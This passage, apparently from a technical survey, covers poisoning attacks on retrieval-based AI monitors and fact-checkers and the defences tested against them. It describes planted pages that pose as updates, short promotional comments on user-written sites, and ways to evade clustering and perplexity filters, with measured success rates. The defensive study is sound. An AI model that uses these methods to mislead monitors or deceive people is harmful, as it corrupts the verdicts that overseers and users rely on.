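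One possible fix is to ask the model whether each document is outdated before it reaches a verdict. Ahmed and colleagues tested only the labelling step. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical texts as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate answering test, it still got 35 of 53 questions wrong after reading the old text. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found that Llama-3.1-70B got 36% of answers wrong when it recognised the outdated passage as outdated but failed to recognise the current one as current, compared with 4% when it recognised both. Deleting whatever the model flags would stop that text from influencing the verdict, but with Llama-3.1-8B it would also remove nearly half of the current texts.

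The date experiment suggests giving the monitor the item's date and each document's validity period, and telling it to rely on a document only if the item's date falls within that period. This should work well if the model is large enough and the periods are correct.

### Ranking newer documents higher

The simplest remedy is to push old documents down the ranking. Ouyang and colleagues did this with a penalty that grew with a document's age, whether or not the document was still correct. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%.

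Ahmed and colleagues combined age with similarity in a re-ranker, a second step that reorders the first search results. It takes the four best matches and scores each document as

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

where recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest, and supersession is 1 if the text contains wording about replacing an earlier rule. For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones.

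With accurate dates, the re-ranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but poisoning remained at 53% to 61%. Chance would not easily explain three of the four reductions. Without dates, the re-ranker's effect ranged from a 4-point reduction to a slight increase. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document in any field, which was worse than ranking by similarity alone.

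Documents can get wrong dates without an attacker. A website may stamp every page with the current date when it changes its design, and a company may upload ten years of manuals in one afternoon. In both cases, a document's recorded date has little to do with the age of its content.

### Recording when a text applies

Nam and colleagues rank by validity period instead. Their system, TimelyRAG, gives each clause a start date s and an end date e, and works out how far the date in question, t, lies outside that period:

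distance = 0 if s ≤ t ≤ e, and otherwise the smaller of |t − s| and |t − e|

The full method adds other date comparisons and converts the total distance into a score, with larger distances scoring lower. It then combines this score with similarity, giving time more weight when the question contains a date. Each clause has its own period because an amendment may leave most of a document in force. An old clause may also still apply to some people, such as students who enrolled before a university changed its graduation rules.

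The team tested TimelyRAG on 12,000 questions about its collection of amended rules, scoring ranking quality from 0 to 1. Word-matching search scored 0.209, and TimelyRAG raised this to 0.282. A strict filter that removed every document outside its validity period scored 0.168, worse than no filter. This is probably because a strict filter discards the right document whenever its dates are missing or misread, while TimelyRAG only ranks it lower. Even a filter with perfect dates scored only 0.332, so much of the difficulty in this artificial collection was unrelated to dates.

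Other systems keep the versions apart in the index. Stuhlmann and colleagues' VersionRAG stores each document as an ordered series of versions. It identifies the document and version a question concerns, then searches only that version. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the answers, accuracy on 869 software questions rose from 40.5% with ordinary retrieval to 94.4% with VersionRAG. On 547 questions about five amended UK laws, it rose from 24.5% to 74.8%.

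Most of the gain came from filtering on version labels, which reached 85.5% on the software questions without the rest of VersionRAG. The full system also compares neighbouring versions and stores the differences, which helps with questions about when something changed. Sometimes no single document answers such a question, because one version has the feature, the previous one lacks it and neither mentions the change.

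VersionRAG suits a monitor that searches a company's own policies, where somebody can label every version. The monitor would also have to request the right version. People asking about software often name the version they mean, but a user's post doesn't name the edition of the hate-speech policy that applies to it, so the operator would have to match the post's date to a version. Stuhlmann and colleagues' system does not convert dates to versions, though adding this would be a small change for a policy library.

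Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *NUGGETINDEX*, go further and split documents into single facts. Each fact has a validity period and a status: active, deprecated (replaced by a newer fact) or contested. The system removes deprecated facts and facts outside their validity period before ranking the rest. On questions built from Wikipedia's revision history, 93.1% of the relevant facts it retrieved were valid for the date in question, compared with 84.0% for ordinary retrieval. The share of answers containing facts from conflicting periods was 7.2%, compared with 16.1% for ordinary retrieval.

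Zerhoudi and colleagues describe this as a gain with no loss of recall, but their results table shows that the share of needed facts that appear in the top 20 fell from 49.7% to 34.3%. Filtering by document date did far worse, cutting the share to 0.2%. A monitor missing these facts would probably return "not enough information" more often.

NuggetIndex's weakest step was finding when a fact stopped being true. It identified an end date in only 67% of the cases that had one, because publishers often replace a rule without announcing that the old one has ended. When the system finds no end date, it treats the fact as valid indefinitely, even if the fact was withdrawn without an announcement. The test also provides little evidence about the deprecated label, since only 84 of its 69,903 facts carried it and switching the label off changed nothing.

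### False documents that pose as updates

All of these remedies make the monitor more likely to discard an older text in favor of a newer one. CorruptRAG exploits that preference by calling the correct answer outdated. *ToxicRAG* uses a single, more detailed document that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several authorities that supposedly endorse the new answer.

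In tests on 100 questions from each of three question sets, with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, ToxicRAG produced the attacker's answer 61% to 91% of the time. A planted document's content seems to matter more than its retrieval rank. On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of questions and a one-document version of PoisonedRAG on 32%, even though ToxicRAG's planted documents ranked first for only 47% of questions and PoisonedRAG's for 90%.

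The conditions strongly favored the attacker. The Natural Questions corpus held at most 127 genuine passages alongside the 100 planted ones, while the full collection has about 2.7 million. Each figure comes from a single run. The results are better evidence that small models adopt the claims in a well-written update than that such a document would rank at the top of a real search.

The ToxicRAG experiments did not include a retriever that favors new documents, so nobody has measured how much such a preference would help the attack. The re-ranker's formula gives some idea, since it puts half of its main weight on the date and adds a bonus for wording about replacing an earlier rule. On the open web, whoever writes a page controls both, so a false update with today's date would get the full score for each. When Ahmed and colleagues tested the ranking with wrong dates, the current document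 always lost.

As a partial safeguard, NuggetIndex replaces an older fact with a newer one only when at least two independent sources support the newer one. Two planted pages that appear independent would meet that requirement, and the true fact would then disappear from the results. Zerhoudi and colleagues say coordinated misinformation is outside the system's scope and needs human review.

Explicit end dates carry a similar risk. The large models in the date experiment followed the end date almost every time and had no way to check it. They would probably also follow a false end date that someone attached to the current 20 mg guideline. The monitor should therefore take validity periods from a record that the people who write the documents cannot edit. A company can keep such a record for its own policies, and some governments publish dated versions of their laws. Most web pages have no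 such record, so the monitor has to judge whether the publisher announcing a change is in a position to know about it.

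## Filtering and outvoting planted documents

Several defences need only the text of the retrieved pages, so a monitor can use them even without a trustworthy record of when a page applies. Filters delete suspicious documents before the monitor reads them. Voting schemes have the monitor read each document separately and then count the verdicts. Most of the tests below used question-answering systems. Two studies tested fact-checkers, and none tested a guardrail.

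### Filters that look for odd writing

Some early attacks on retrieval planted near-gibberish that happened to rank high, and designers built filters to find it. The usual measure is perplexity, which rises when a language model finds a text hard to predict. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, score a text T of n words as

score(T) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(w_i | the words before w_i)

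where p is the probability that the language model gives to each word w_i. Fluent text scores low and gibberish scores high.

Cheng and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on PoisonedRAG's texts. Across three question sets, it missed 41% to 59% of the planted texts and deleted 40% to 70% of the genuine ones. On two of the three sets, it deleted a larger share of the genuine texts than of the planted ones, so deleting at random would have worked better.

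Cheng and colleagues' own filter did much better, missing 4% to 8% of the planted texts and deleting 3% to 10% of the honest ones. It splits each text in half and compares the perplexity of the halves, and it also flags texts that are unusually similar to the question. The comparison suits PoisonedRAG, whose texts have two separately written parts. They report that the filter also withstood two attacks designed to evade it. Comparing halves should work much less well on a passage written in one piece.

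Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, fitted a filter even more closely to one attack, PoisonedRAG. They noticed that the attack's texts are dense with words from the question and the false answer, so the filter deletes any text with too many such words for its length. A health service's page that answers the same question in two plain sentences could be similarly dense with words from the question and its answer, so the filter might delete it too.

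ADMIT, the attack on fact-checkers that tests its passages against genuine evidence before planting them, leaves few such traces. Wu and colleagues ran a fake-news classifier on 2,000 ADMIT passages, and it flagged only 53. The best general-purpose anomaly detector they tried distinguished planted passages from genuine ones with 68% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Both kinds of passage use the vocabulary and tone of ordinary reporting, so a filter that examines them one at a time has little to distinguish them by.

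### Filters that compare documents

An attacker who plants five texts about one question usually produces them all the same way, so they tend to resemble each other. *TrustRAG* (2025) therefore uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the embeddings of the retrieved documents into two groups, and treats a tightly packed group as suspicious. It then combines the remaining documents with the model's built-in knowledge.

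When Cheng and colleagues tested TrustRAG, it caught at least 92% of PoisonedRAG's texts on each question set. But when there was no attack, it deleted 21% to 47% of the legitimate texts. One likely reason is that TrustRAG uses K-means to sort texts into two groups, and K-means returns two groups even when no texts have been planted.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, found a smaller loss of accuracy. With no attack, TrustRAG's answers were between 7 points less accurate and 5 points more accurate than an undefended system's, depending on the model and questions. With one PoisonedRAG text among ten documents, the attack succeeded on 8% to 24% of questions, compared with 32% to 61% without a defence. A single planted text cannot form a group, so the model's built-in knowledge probably provided much of the protection. This result is less reassuring for monitors, which often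 search because they lack such knowledge.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, also look for tight groups, but their filter deletes nothing unless it finds a group of at least three. It retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-identical copies and groups the rest by similarity. Each group then gets a score:

suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) / spread

Relevance is the similarity between the question and the group's centre, and spread is the average distance of the group's documents from that centre. The filter deletes the group with the highest score.

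With five PoisonedRAG texts among the ten documents, GuardRAG lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 23–40% to 0–8%, depending on the question set. Deleting the suspicious group reduced the success rate far more than retrieving extra documents did. In a test with three planted texts and Llama-2-13B, an old model, reading ten documents instead of five lowered the rate only from 76% to 74%, while the full method lowered it to 3%.

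An attacker who knows about GuardRAG's filter can make the planted texts less alike. Jiao and colleagues let an attacker write 15 texts and use feedback from the filter to choose the five that grouped together least. This attack succeeded on 23% of questions with the filter and 77% without it. Even with the filter, only 64% of the answers were correct.

Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that when the retriever returns only a few planted documents, they may not form a recognisable pattern. One or two cannot make up an eligible group by themselves, yet a single ADMIT passage was often enough to reverse GPT-4o's verdict. The filter was designed for coordinated attacks and does little to stop an attacker who needs only one effective document.

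Conversely, a filter can delete honest documents because they agree closely. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages to a clean set of search results, GuardRAG deleted about 36% of the honest documents, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In the kidney-drug example, several hospitals might summarise the current guideline in similar words. The filter could then delete all their pages as a suspicious group and keep the seller's page because it doesn't resemble the others.

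Another way to find a planted document is to remove each document in turn and see whether the answer changes. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) does this and deletes the document whose removal most changes the answer or most reduces the model's uncertainty. No attack succeeded against this defence in the paper's tests, but the attacks were weak. Without a defence they succeeded at most about 10% of the time, and at most one of the five documents that the model read was planted.

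Kumar and colleagues point out that two planted documents that agree can both go undetected, because removing either one leaves the other to support the false answer. Their method may also delete an honest document that contains a unique fact. For example, if only the current guideline gives the 20 mg limit, removing it changes the critic's verdict, so the guideline looks suspicious.

Two planted documents that agree could therefore defeat both methods, because GuardRAG deletes only larger groups and Kumar and colleagues' test can handle only one planted document. Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the test after each deletion but have not measured how well this works.

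### Planted text in the training evidence

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir test filters against fluent text written to mislead a fact-checker. Their fact-checker retrieves sentences about a claim and passes them to DeBERTa, a small classifier that outputs the verdict. They use two collections of real claims: RAWFC, which has three possible verdicts, and LIAR-RAW, which has six, from true to "pants on fire".

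For each claim in the training data, a language model wrote five misleading sentences. This added 8,060 sentences to RAWFC's evidence (3.1% of the enlarged collection) and 50,325 to LIAR-RAW's (7.4%). The planted sentences ranked disproportionately high, filling 35.2% of the top ten places in the worst case, on LIAR-RAW.

Qazi and colleagues measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of a verdict such as "false":

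F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A system that labels everything false has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 is modest.

The largest loss was on LIAR-RAW, where F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148. This is 13 points in absolute terms and 46.9% in relative terms:

(0.280 − 0.148) / 0.280 ≈ 0.47

The fact-checker was already weak, and afterwards it scored about as well as random guessing would if the six verdicts were equally common. The 46.9% figure comes from a single training run, but losses averaged over five runs of a later test were similar, at 48% and 50%. On RAWFC, no run lost more than 15.2%.

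Qazi and colleagues put the planted sentences only in the evidence used to train the classifier, and the evidence it retrieved for the test claims was clean. The losses therefore show the effect of training a classifier on misleading evidence, but give little information about how a monitor would handle a planted page it retrieves after training. The weakness is still relevant to monitors such as Class-RAG, whose developers trained it on prompts with retrieved examples attached.

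The team's own filter, GLAD, starts from the idea that genuine evidence about a claim hangs together. The filter retrieves k = 20 sentences and measures the coherence of each sentence e_i as its average similarity to the others:

coh(e_i) = (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ cos(v_i, v_j), summed over all j ≠ i

Here v_i is the embedding of sentence e_i, and the suspicion score is 1 − coh(e_i). Suppose three genuine sentences have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and a planted one has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them. The genuine sentences have a coherence of about 0.73 and the planted one 0.60, so the planted one gets a higher suspicion score.

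Now suppose the attacker plants three sentences with similarities of 0.9 to each other, while everything else stays the same. The planted sentences have a coherence of 0.72, and the coherence of the genuine sentences falls to 0.68, so the genuine ones now look more suspicious. GuardRAG instead treats close agreement as a warning sign, so it might catch this group but miss the single planted sentence.

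GLAD's other signal sorts the sentences into three groups by vocabulary, treats the largest group as genuine, and penalises sentences that are far from that group or belong to a small one. Used alone, this signal was harmful because it mostly removed genuine evidence. Combined with the coherence signal, it raised the share of planted sentences caught from 57–78% to 70–86%.

RAGDefender, an earlier filter that also uses word groups and embeddings, caught only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences. Its developers had reported 94% detection accuracy against passages that an algorithm had optimised to rank high. In these tests the filters cut the 20 retrieved sentences to 10, so random deletion would have caught about half of the planted ones. GLAD did better than random deletion, while RAGDefender did worse.

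Catching planted sentences does not necessarily restore accuracy. Qazi and colleagues define recovery as the share of the lost F1 that a filter regains:

recovery = (F1 with filter − F1 under attack) / (F1 on clean evidence − F1 under attack)

On LIAR-RAW, they obtained these results with two retrievers, one using the Nomic embedding model and the other a Qwen model:

| Filter | Caught, Nomic | Recovered, Nomic | Caught, Qwen | Recovered, Qwen |
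|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 35% | 8% | 38% | 3% |
| TrustRAG | 55% | 47% | 54% | 70% |
| Coherence alone | 58% | 45% | 57% | 54% |
| GLAD | 72% | 73% | 70% | 80% |

With the Qwen retriever, filtering by coherence alone caught slightly more planted sentences than TrustRAG but recovered much less accuracy. Detection measures only how many planted sentences a filter removes, while recovery also depends on how much genuine evidence it deletes and how misleading the remaining planted sentences are. A filter that catches nine weak planted sentences but misses a persuasive one can have a high detection rate and still recover little accuracy.

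This is less clear on RAWFC because the attack did little damage there. F1 fell by only about 0.04, roughly the amount it varied between runs, so recovery ranged from −116% to 139%, and most of that spread is probably noise. On clean evidence, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, so leaving it on permanently would do little harm.

The comparison with TrustRAG also needs some care, because Qazi and colleagues describe it as deleting the smaller of the two groups, whereas TrustRAG's developers describe looking for a dense group. One language model, which was not told about GLAD, wrote all the planted sentences. Qazi and colleagues say that an attacker who knew about GLAD could match the vocabulary of the genuine evidence, and they call testing this the most pressing next step.

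### When a vote is safe

In voting, the monitor reads each document separately, reaches a verdict from each, and returns the verdict with the most votes. It does not have to decide which documents are bad. A planted document can affect only its own vote, even if it contains hidden instructions that would otherwise control the whole verdict. RobustRAG uses this approach for question answering.

This makes it possible to calculate how many planted documents a vote can withstand. Suppose that with a clean corpus, n1 of the top-k documents vote for the right verdict and n2 vote for the runner-up. An attacker then gets m planted documents into the top-k, where they push out m genuine ones. In the worst case, all the displaced documents would have voted for the right verdict, and all the planted ones vote for the runner-up. The right verdict still wins if

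n1 − m > n2 + m

or, equivalently,

n1 − n2 > 2m

Each planted document can reduce the lead by two votes, because it removes a vote from one side and adds a vote to the other. If ten documents split nine to one, the lead is eight:

| Planted documents | Votes for the right verdict | Votes for the wrong verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | right |
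| 3 | 6 | 4 | right |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | wrong |

An operator sees only the votes after any attack, but can apply the same calculation to them. If the winning verdict leads by more than 2m votes, then m planted documents cannot have changed the winner. If the vote is seven to three, for example, one planted document cannot have changed the winner, but two might have.

The lead can never exceed k, so the guarantee always covers fewer than k/2 planted documents. If all the documents the monitor reads are planted, the right verdict gets no votes, and no counting method can recover it. The guarantee also assumes that the genuine documents mostly support the right verdict. If a search returns six old versions of a rule and one current version, the old rule wins six to one without any attack.

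CaseLaw, the monitor that counts the labels of similar past cases, already votes in this way. If its 16 retrieved cases split 13 to 3, four planted cases cannot change the result. Voting suits labelled examples because each has its own label, so the system loses little by considering them separately. It can lose much more by reading pieces of factual evidence separately.

### What separate reading loses

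Suppose only one of ten retrieved pages gives the drug's dose for kidney patients. If the other nine give no dose, the correct dose leads by one vote. A single planted page can then tie the vote, or win it by pushing the correct page out of the results. If the other nine instead give a higher dose meant for healthy patients, the correct dose loses even without an attack.

Such cases may be common, since most of the questions that Zhang and colleagues checked had fewer than three relevant texts in the top five. A lead of two votes to none is too small to guarantee safety against even one planted document.

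Separate reading also fails when the answer depends on combining documents. One page may give the old 40 mg limit while another says the society has withdrawn the guideline. A critic that reads both can reject 40 mg. In a vote, the first page supports 40 mg and the second may not mention a dose, so the old limit can win.

Quan and colleagues measured a loss of this kind on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from more than one document. With no attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy from 71–76% to 55–57%, depending on the model. On MS MARCO, a set of search queries, the change ranged from a 7-point loss to a 5-point gain.

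With one PoisonedRAG text among ten documents, RobustRAG reduced the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 51–61% to 23–34%. On many of the remaining questions, the correct answer evidently lacked a large enough lead to withstand the planted text. On MS MARCO, the success rate fell from about a third to 3–13%.

Jiao and colleagues tested RobustRAG with more planted texts. With three planted texts among ten, it lowered the attack's success rate on Llama-2-13B from about 70% to between 20% and 33%. With five, the attack still succeeded on 62% to 76% of questions. On GPT-4o with three planted texts, the attack's success rate was between 22% and 32% without RobustRAG, and RobustRAG changed it by no more than five points in either direction.

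Cheng and colleagues report a better result than the voting calculation would suggest. The attacker planted five texts per question, as many as the system normally read, yet RobustRAG answered 53% to 63% of questions correctly. Without a defence, the system answered none correctly. A vote among five texts that all supported the false answer could not produce correct answers, so either the system read some genuine texts or the model sometimes did not give the false answer when it read a planted one.

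### Votes against persuasive evidence

Wu and colleagues tested three ways of combining evidence against the ADMIT attack, and voting did worst. They used GPT-4o as the fact-checker, with ten passages per claim, five of them planted. When each passage counted as a separate vote, the attack succeeded more often on all four datasets than it did with no defence. Its average success rate rose by 21.3 percentage points, from about 68% to about 89%.

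Wu and colleagues suggest that a genuine passage often covers only part of a claim, so reading it alone leads to a verdict of "not enough information". The attacker writes each planted passage to settle the claim by itself, so it nearly always yields a vote the attacker can use. Five planted passages can then outvote five genuine ones, even when the genuine ones together would show that the claim is false.

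Another version grouped similar passages and gave each group one vote. The third also added a passage that GPT-4o wrote from its built-in knowledge, then used the verdict from the group in which the model was most confident. Both versions lowered the attack's success but did not stop it. The simplest vote made the fact-checker less safe than reading all the passages together. The voting guarantee would not have applied to any of these votes, because half of the passages were planted.

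Quan and colleagues use the idea of a majority differently in RAGSentinel. Their system does not count answers. Instead, a separate encoder model processes the question alone and then with each document, and the system records how much each document shifts the encoder's internal state. It removes the part of the shift that all the documents share, then looks for the centre of what remains:

c = the point x that minimises Σ ‖x − z_i‖

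where z_i is the remaining shift for document i. This point, called the geometric median, stays near the majority even if a minority of documents lie far away. The filter deletes documents that are far from the centre or from their nearest neighbours, and the answering model reads the rest together.

Quan and colleagues proved that the filter removes every planted document if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted, the genuine ones shift the encoder in similar ways, and the planted ones shift it differently enough. An operator can guess how many documents are planted, but has no easy way to check the other two conditions for a new question.

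With one planted document among ten, attacks succeeded on at most 11% of questions. With four, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. Planted documents were still a minority, so the conditions about the encoder must have failed for many questions. Even without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by up to 15 points with Llama-3.1-8B. Quan and colleagues did not test the filter against ADMIT's passages.

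All of these methods count documents, and one person can publish several. A fact-checker could instead give each publisher one vote, so that five pages from the same seller would count once. It would need to know which pages came from the same publisher, and it may not be able to tell from their text alone.

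## Judging evidence by its source

Source vetting means judging how far to trust a document by who published it and who could have altered it. The filters and votes described so far rely on the documents' content. In the kidney-drug example, checking the publisher would expose the seller's page, no matter how much it reads like a guideline. Ruling out the withdrawn guideline would still require a validity period.

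### Whether models already attend to sources

Language models do respond to a source's name without any instruction to do so. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, product or place. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model answered a multiple-choice question about it. The team measured how far naming the sources moved the answer:

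source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the value in table A. The sources were invented too, so a real newspaper's reputation could not affect the result. Eleven of the 13 models favored both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users.

Repetition overturned this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice under the same username, the models switched to it from the government's version, an average shift of 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users produced a shift of 34 points. But when a single table carried both usernames, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version. They were evidently responding to the repeated text, since adding a second username without a second copy had little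 effect. Instructing the models to disregard repetition usually didn't restore the original ranking. Extra training combined with an instruction worked better, cutting the shift in one small model from 33 points to 7.

These were old models that had to answer without reasoning first. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, several of them from 2026, as agents that choose products, hotels and academic papers. They took pairs of items that met the same requirements and swapped their web addresses, leaving the titles and descriptions alone. Every model was more likely to choose an item when it had the favored address, by 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels.

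Such preferences can come from training. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which one invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when the two products were equally good. A preference learned this way reflects which names used to accompany good answers and involves no check on who can write to the page today. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that source preferences sometimes completely override content and that simple prompts often fail to remove them.

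Models also give more weight to sources that look rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source supported an outlying figure with a description of its methods and, in some versions, impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample. Adding impossible statistics moved the models' estimates toward that figure about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Yet the models almost always spotted the impossible margin when they reviewed the claim by itself. Telling them exactly which statistical checks to run didn't solve the problem, because the models that became more suspicious of impossible statistics also became more suspicious of valid ones.

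### Short comments in AI research reports

In June 2026, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported on a Cornell study of text posted by ordinary users. Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*, summarised the study, not quite accurately, as showing that algorithms give more weight to ordinary users than to reliable sources.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested three open systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. The systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and answered 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. For each system and topic, the team picked the user-written page that came up most often. Whenever a search returned that page, the team's software edited the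 short extract the system read, adding about 13 words to promote an invented business or product. The team did this without posting anything on the live web.

| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invented entity | Report named it, once the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

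The last column shows the study's headline range of 38% to 51%. The attack succeeded in 22% to 37% of all reports. It also worked when the systems read whole Reddit threads with a longer promotion at the end. The promotion was at most 4% of what they read, but 30% to 53% of the reports that drew on an altered thread named the invented entity.

The experiment never tested a comment against a reliable source that contradicted it. No newspaper had written that the invented restaurant didn't exist, and a report that lists five restaurants can add a sixth without rejecting anything. The study does show that these systems barely discount a stranger's remark, which is already a problem for a monitor investigating something few people have written about.

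People have a motive to try this. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide companies were spamming a biohacker forum. The Cornell team then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, and 10% of the resulting reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

### Approved lists and reputation ratings

An approved list keeps only documents from the sites it names, whereas a blocklist keeps everything except documents from those it names. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tried a blocklist of eight sites with user-written content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This necessarily stops their attack, because the altered pages are all on those sites. With the blocklist, Co-STORM read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality rating of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The ratings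 came from a small language model, and the team doubts that they capture what a report loses without first-hand accounts.

The best test on fact-checkers gives less encouraging results. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected claims for which a Google search had returned both supporting and refuting pages. They tested several ways of using publisher ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The table shows F1 out of 100, averaged over the two verdicts, on 287 claims where people had confirmed that the evidence conflicted.

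| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Remove poorly rated sources | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Rank well-rated sources higher | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Show the model a description of each source | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

Removing poorly rated sources made almost no difference, and ranking sources by reputation made results worse. Ge and colleagues point out that a reputable publisher may have nothing relevant to the claim, so its page takes the place of a more useful one. Deleting dubious pages can also remove context that helps a model recognise misinformation. Descriptions helped all three models, but by less than three points, and some of that gain could be due to chance.

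Many publishers had no rating, so the team had a language model search for information about each one and write a description. When the filter also relied on these descriptions, F1 was 1.6 to 5.1 points lower than with no source information. An operator is probably better off marking a publisher as unknown than deleting its pages based on a model's guess about its reputation.

In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the claims came with ordinary search results, and nobody had planted pages to defeat the fact-checkers. A list might help more against an attacker who can plant pages only on unlisted sites, but we can't tell from this experiment how much more.

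### Scores for authority and timeliness

Instead of keeping or discarding a document, a monitor can score it. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, built DeepResearchGuard, a guardrail for research agents that checks the user's request, the research plan, the references and the final report. At the reference stage, a language model reads the address, title and content of each reference and rates its helpfulness h, authority a and timeliness t from 1 to 5. The score is their average:

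score = (h + a + t) / 3

If the model flags the reference as malicious, the score drops to the minimum. All the references then go to the part of the system that writes the report, with their scores and flags attached.

The measured effect was small. On 828 test queries with o4-mini, a model from 2025, the checks on the request and the plan gave a defence success rate of 48.4%. Adding the reference stage raised it to 50.1%, a difference of about 14 queries, while wrongful refusals rose from 6.5% to 6.8%. This stage both scores references and looks for malicious ones, so the scores may account for only part of the gain. The guard detected malicious references in only 12% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the benchmark consists of harmful or badly formed requests, so it provides little evidence about how the guard handles false pages retrieved for an honest question.

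Averaging the three scores can also hide a page's lack of authority. Suppose the seller's page gets 5 for helpfulness because it answers the exact question, 5 for timeliness because it appeared yesterday, and 1 for authority. The current guideline gets 5 for authority but 3 for helpfulness, because the dose is in a table on page 40, and 3 for timeliness. Both average 3.67. Requiring a minimum authority score would separate them. But a language model would still be judging authority from text the publisher controls, so the rating should use a record of the publisher's identity from outside the page.

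### Records of origin and control over the index

A record of origin lists who wrote a document, where the system obtained it and who has changed it since. The operator can store a hash with the record, which is a short string computed from the document's text. Changing even one word of the text changes the hash, so the monitor recomputes it before using the document and compares the result with the stored one. If they differ, the text has changed since somebody approved it. Write control works earlier, by limiting who may add or edit documents in the index.

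Few researchers have studied these controls, so there are few measurements of how much protection they give. Xu and colleagues found that only 4 of 56 papers on defences mainly concerned the integrity of the corpus, including records of origin and ways to repair a corpus after an attack. Most of the papers on attacks concerned poisoning the corpus.

Source checks can stop a planted document before it enters a private corpus. If only three named employees can add to a policy library and a second person approves each change, an outsider has to compromise one of them first. A monitor that indexes the open web doesn't get this protection, because anyone who publishes a page can in effect add to its index. A record of origin also doesn't show whether the approved text was true, so the withdrawn guideline would have a perfect record.

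### Reliability estimated from agreement

Operators can also try to use sources' answers to estimate how reliable each source is. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a question-answering design that keeps each source's documents separate, gets an answer from each source and takes a weighted vote. The operator decides what counts as a source, which can be as small as a single social media account.

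The weights matter a great deal. If a source gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question with probability v, and sources make their mistakes independently, a standard result in statistics gives the best weight as

weight = log(v / (1 − v))

A source that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, while one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. It would take eight of the weaker sources to outvote the stronger one, compared with two in an ordinary vote.

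Estimating v by having people check each source's facts is slow, as the paper notes. An automatic method can instead put the same questions to many sources and estimate each one's reliability from how often it agrees with the rest. But agreement indicates accuracy only when the sources reached their answers independently. If eight sites copied one weak source, the formula would count them as eight opinions, which would outweigh the strong source. The copies would also raise each other's estimated reliability by agreeing. Even a good average is weak evidence of accuracy on a rare question, since a site can be right about football every day and wrong about a kidney drug.

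### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to approved lists is that they leave out new and local subjects, which are also where a monitor most needs to search. Nobody has rated last week's website or a neighborhood newsletter, and forum posts may be the best evidence on questions about brunch in a particular city. An operator can reduce the problem by having the monitor read an unlisted page, search for confirmation, and return "not enough information" if no vetted source supports it. This avoids confident errors but leaves more unresolved cases for somebody to review.

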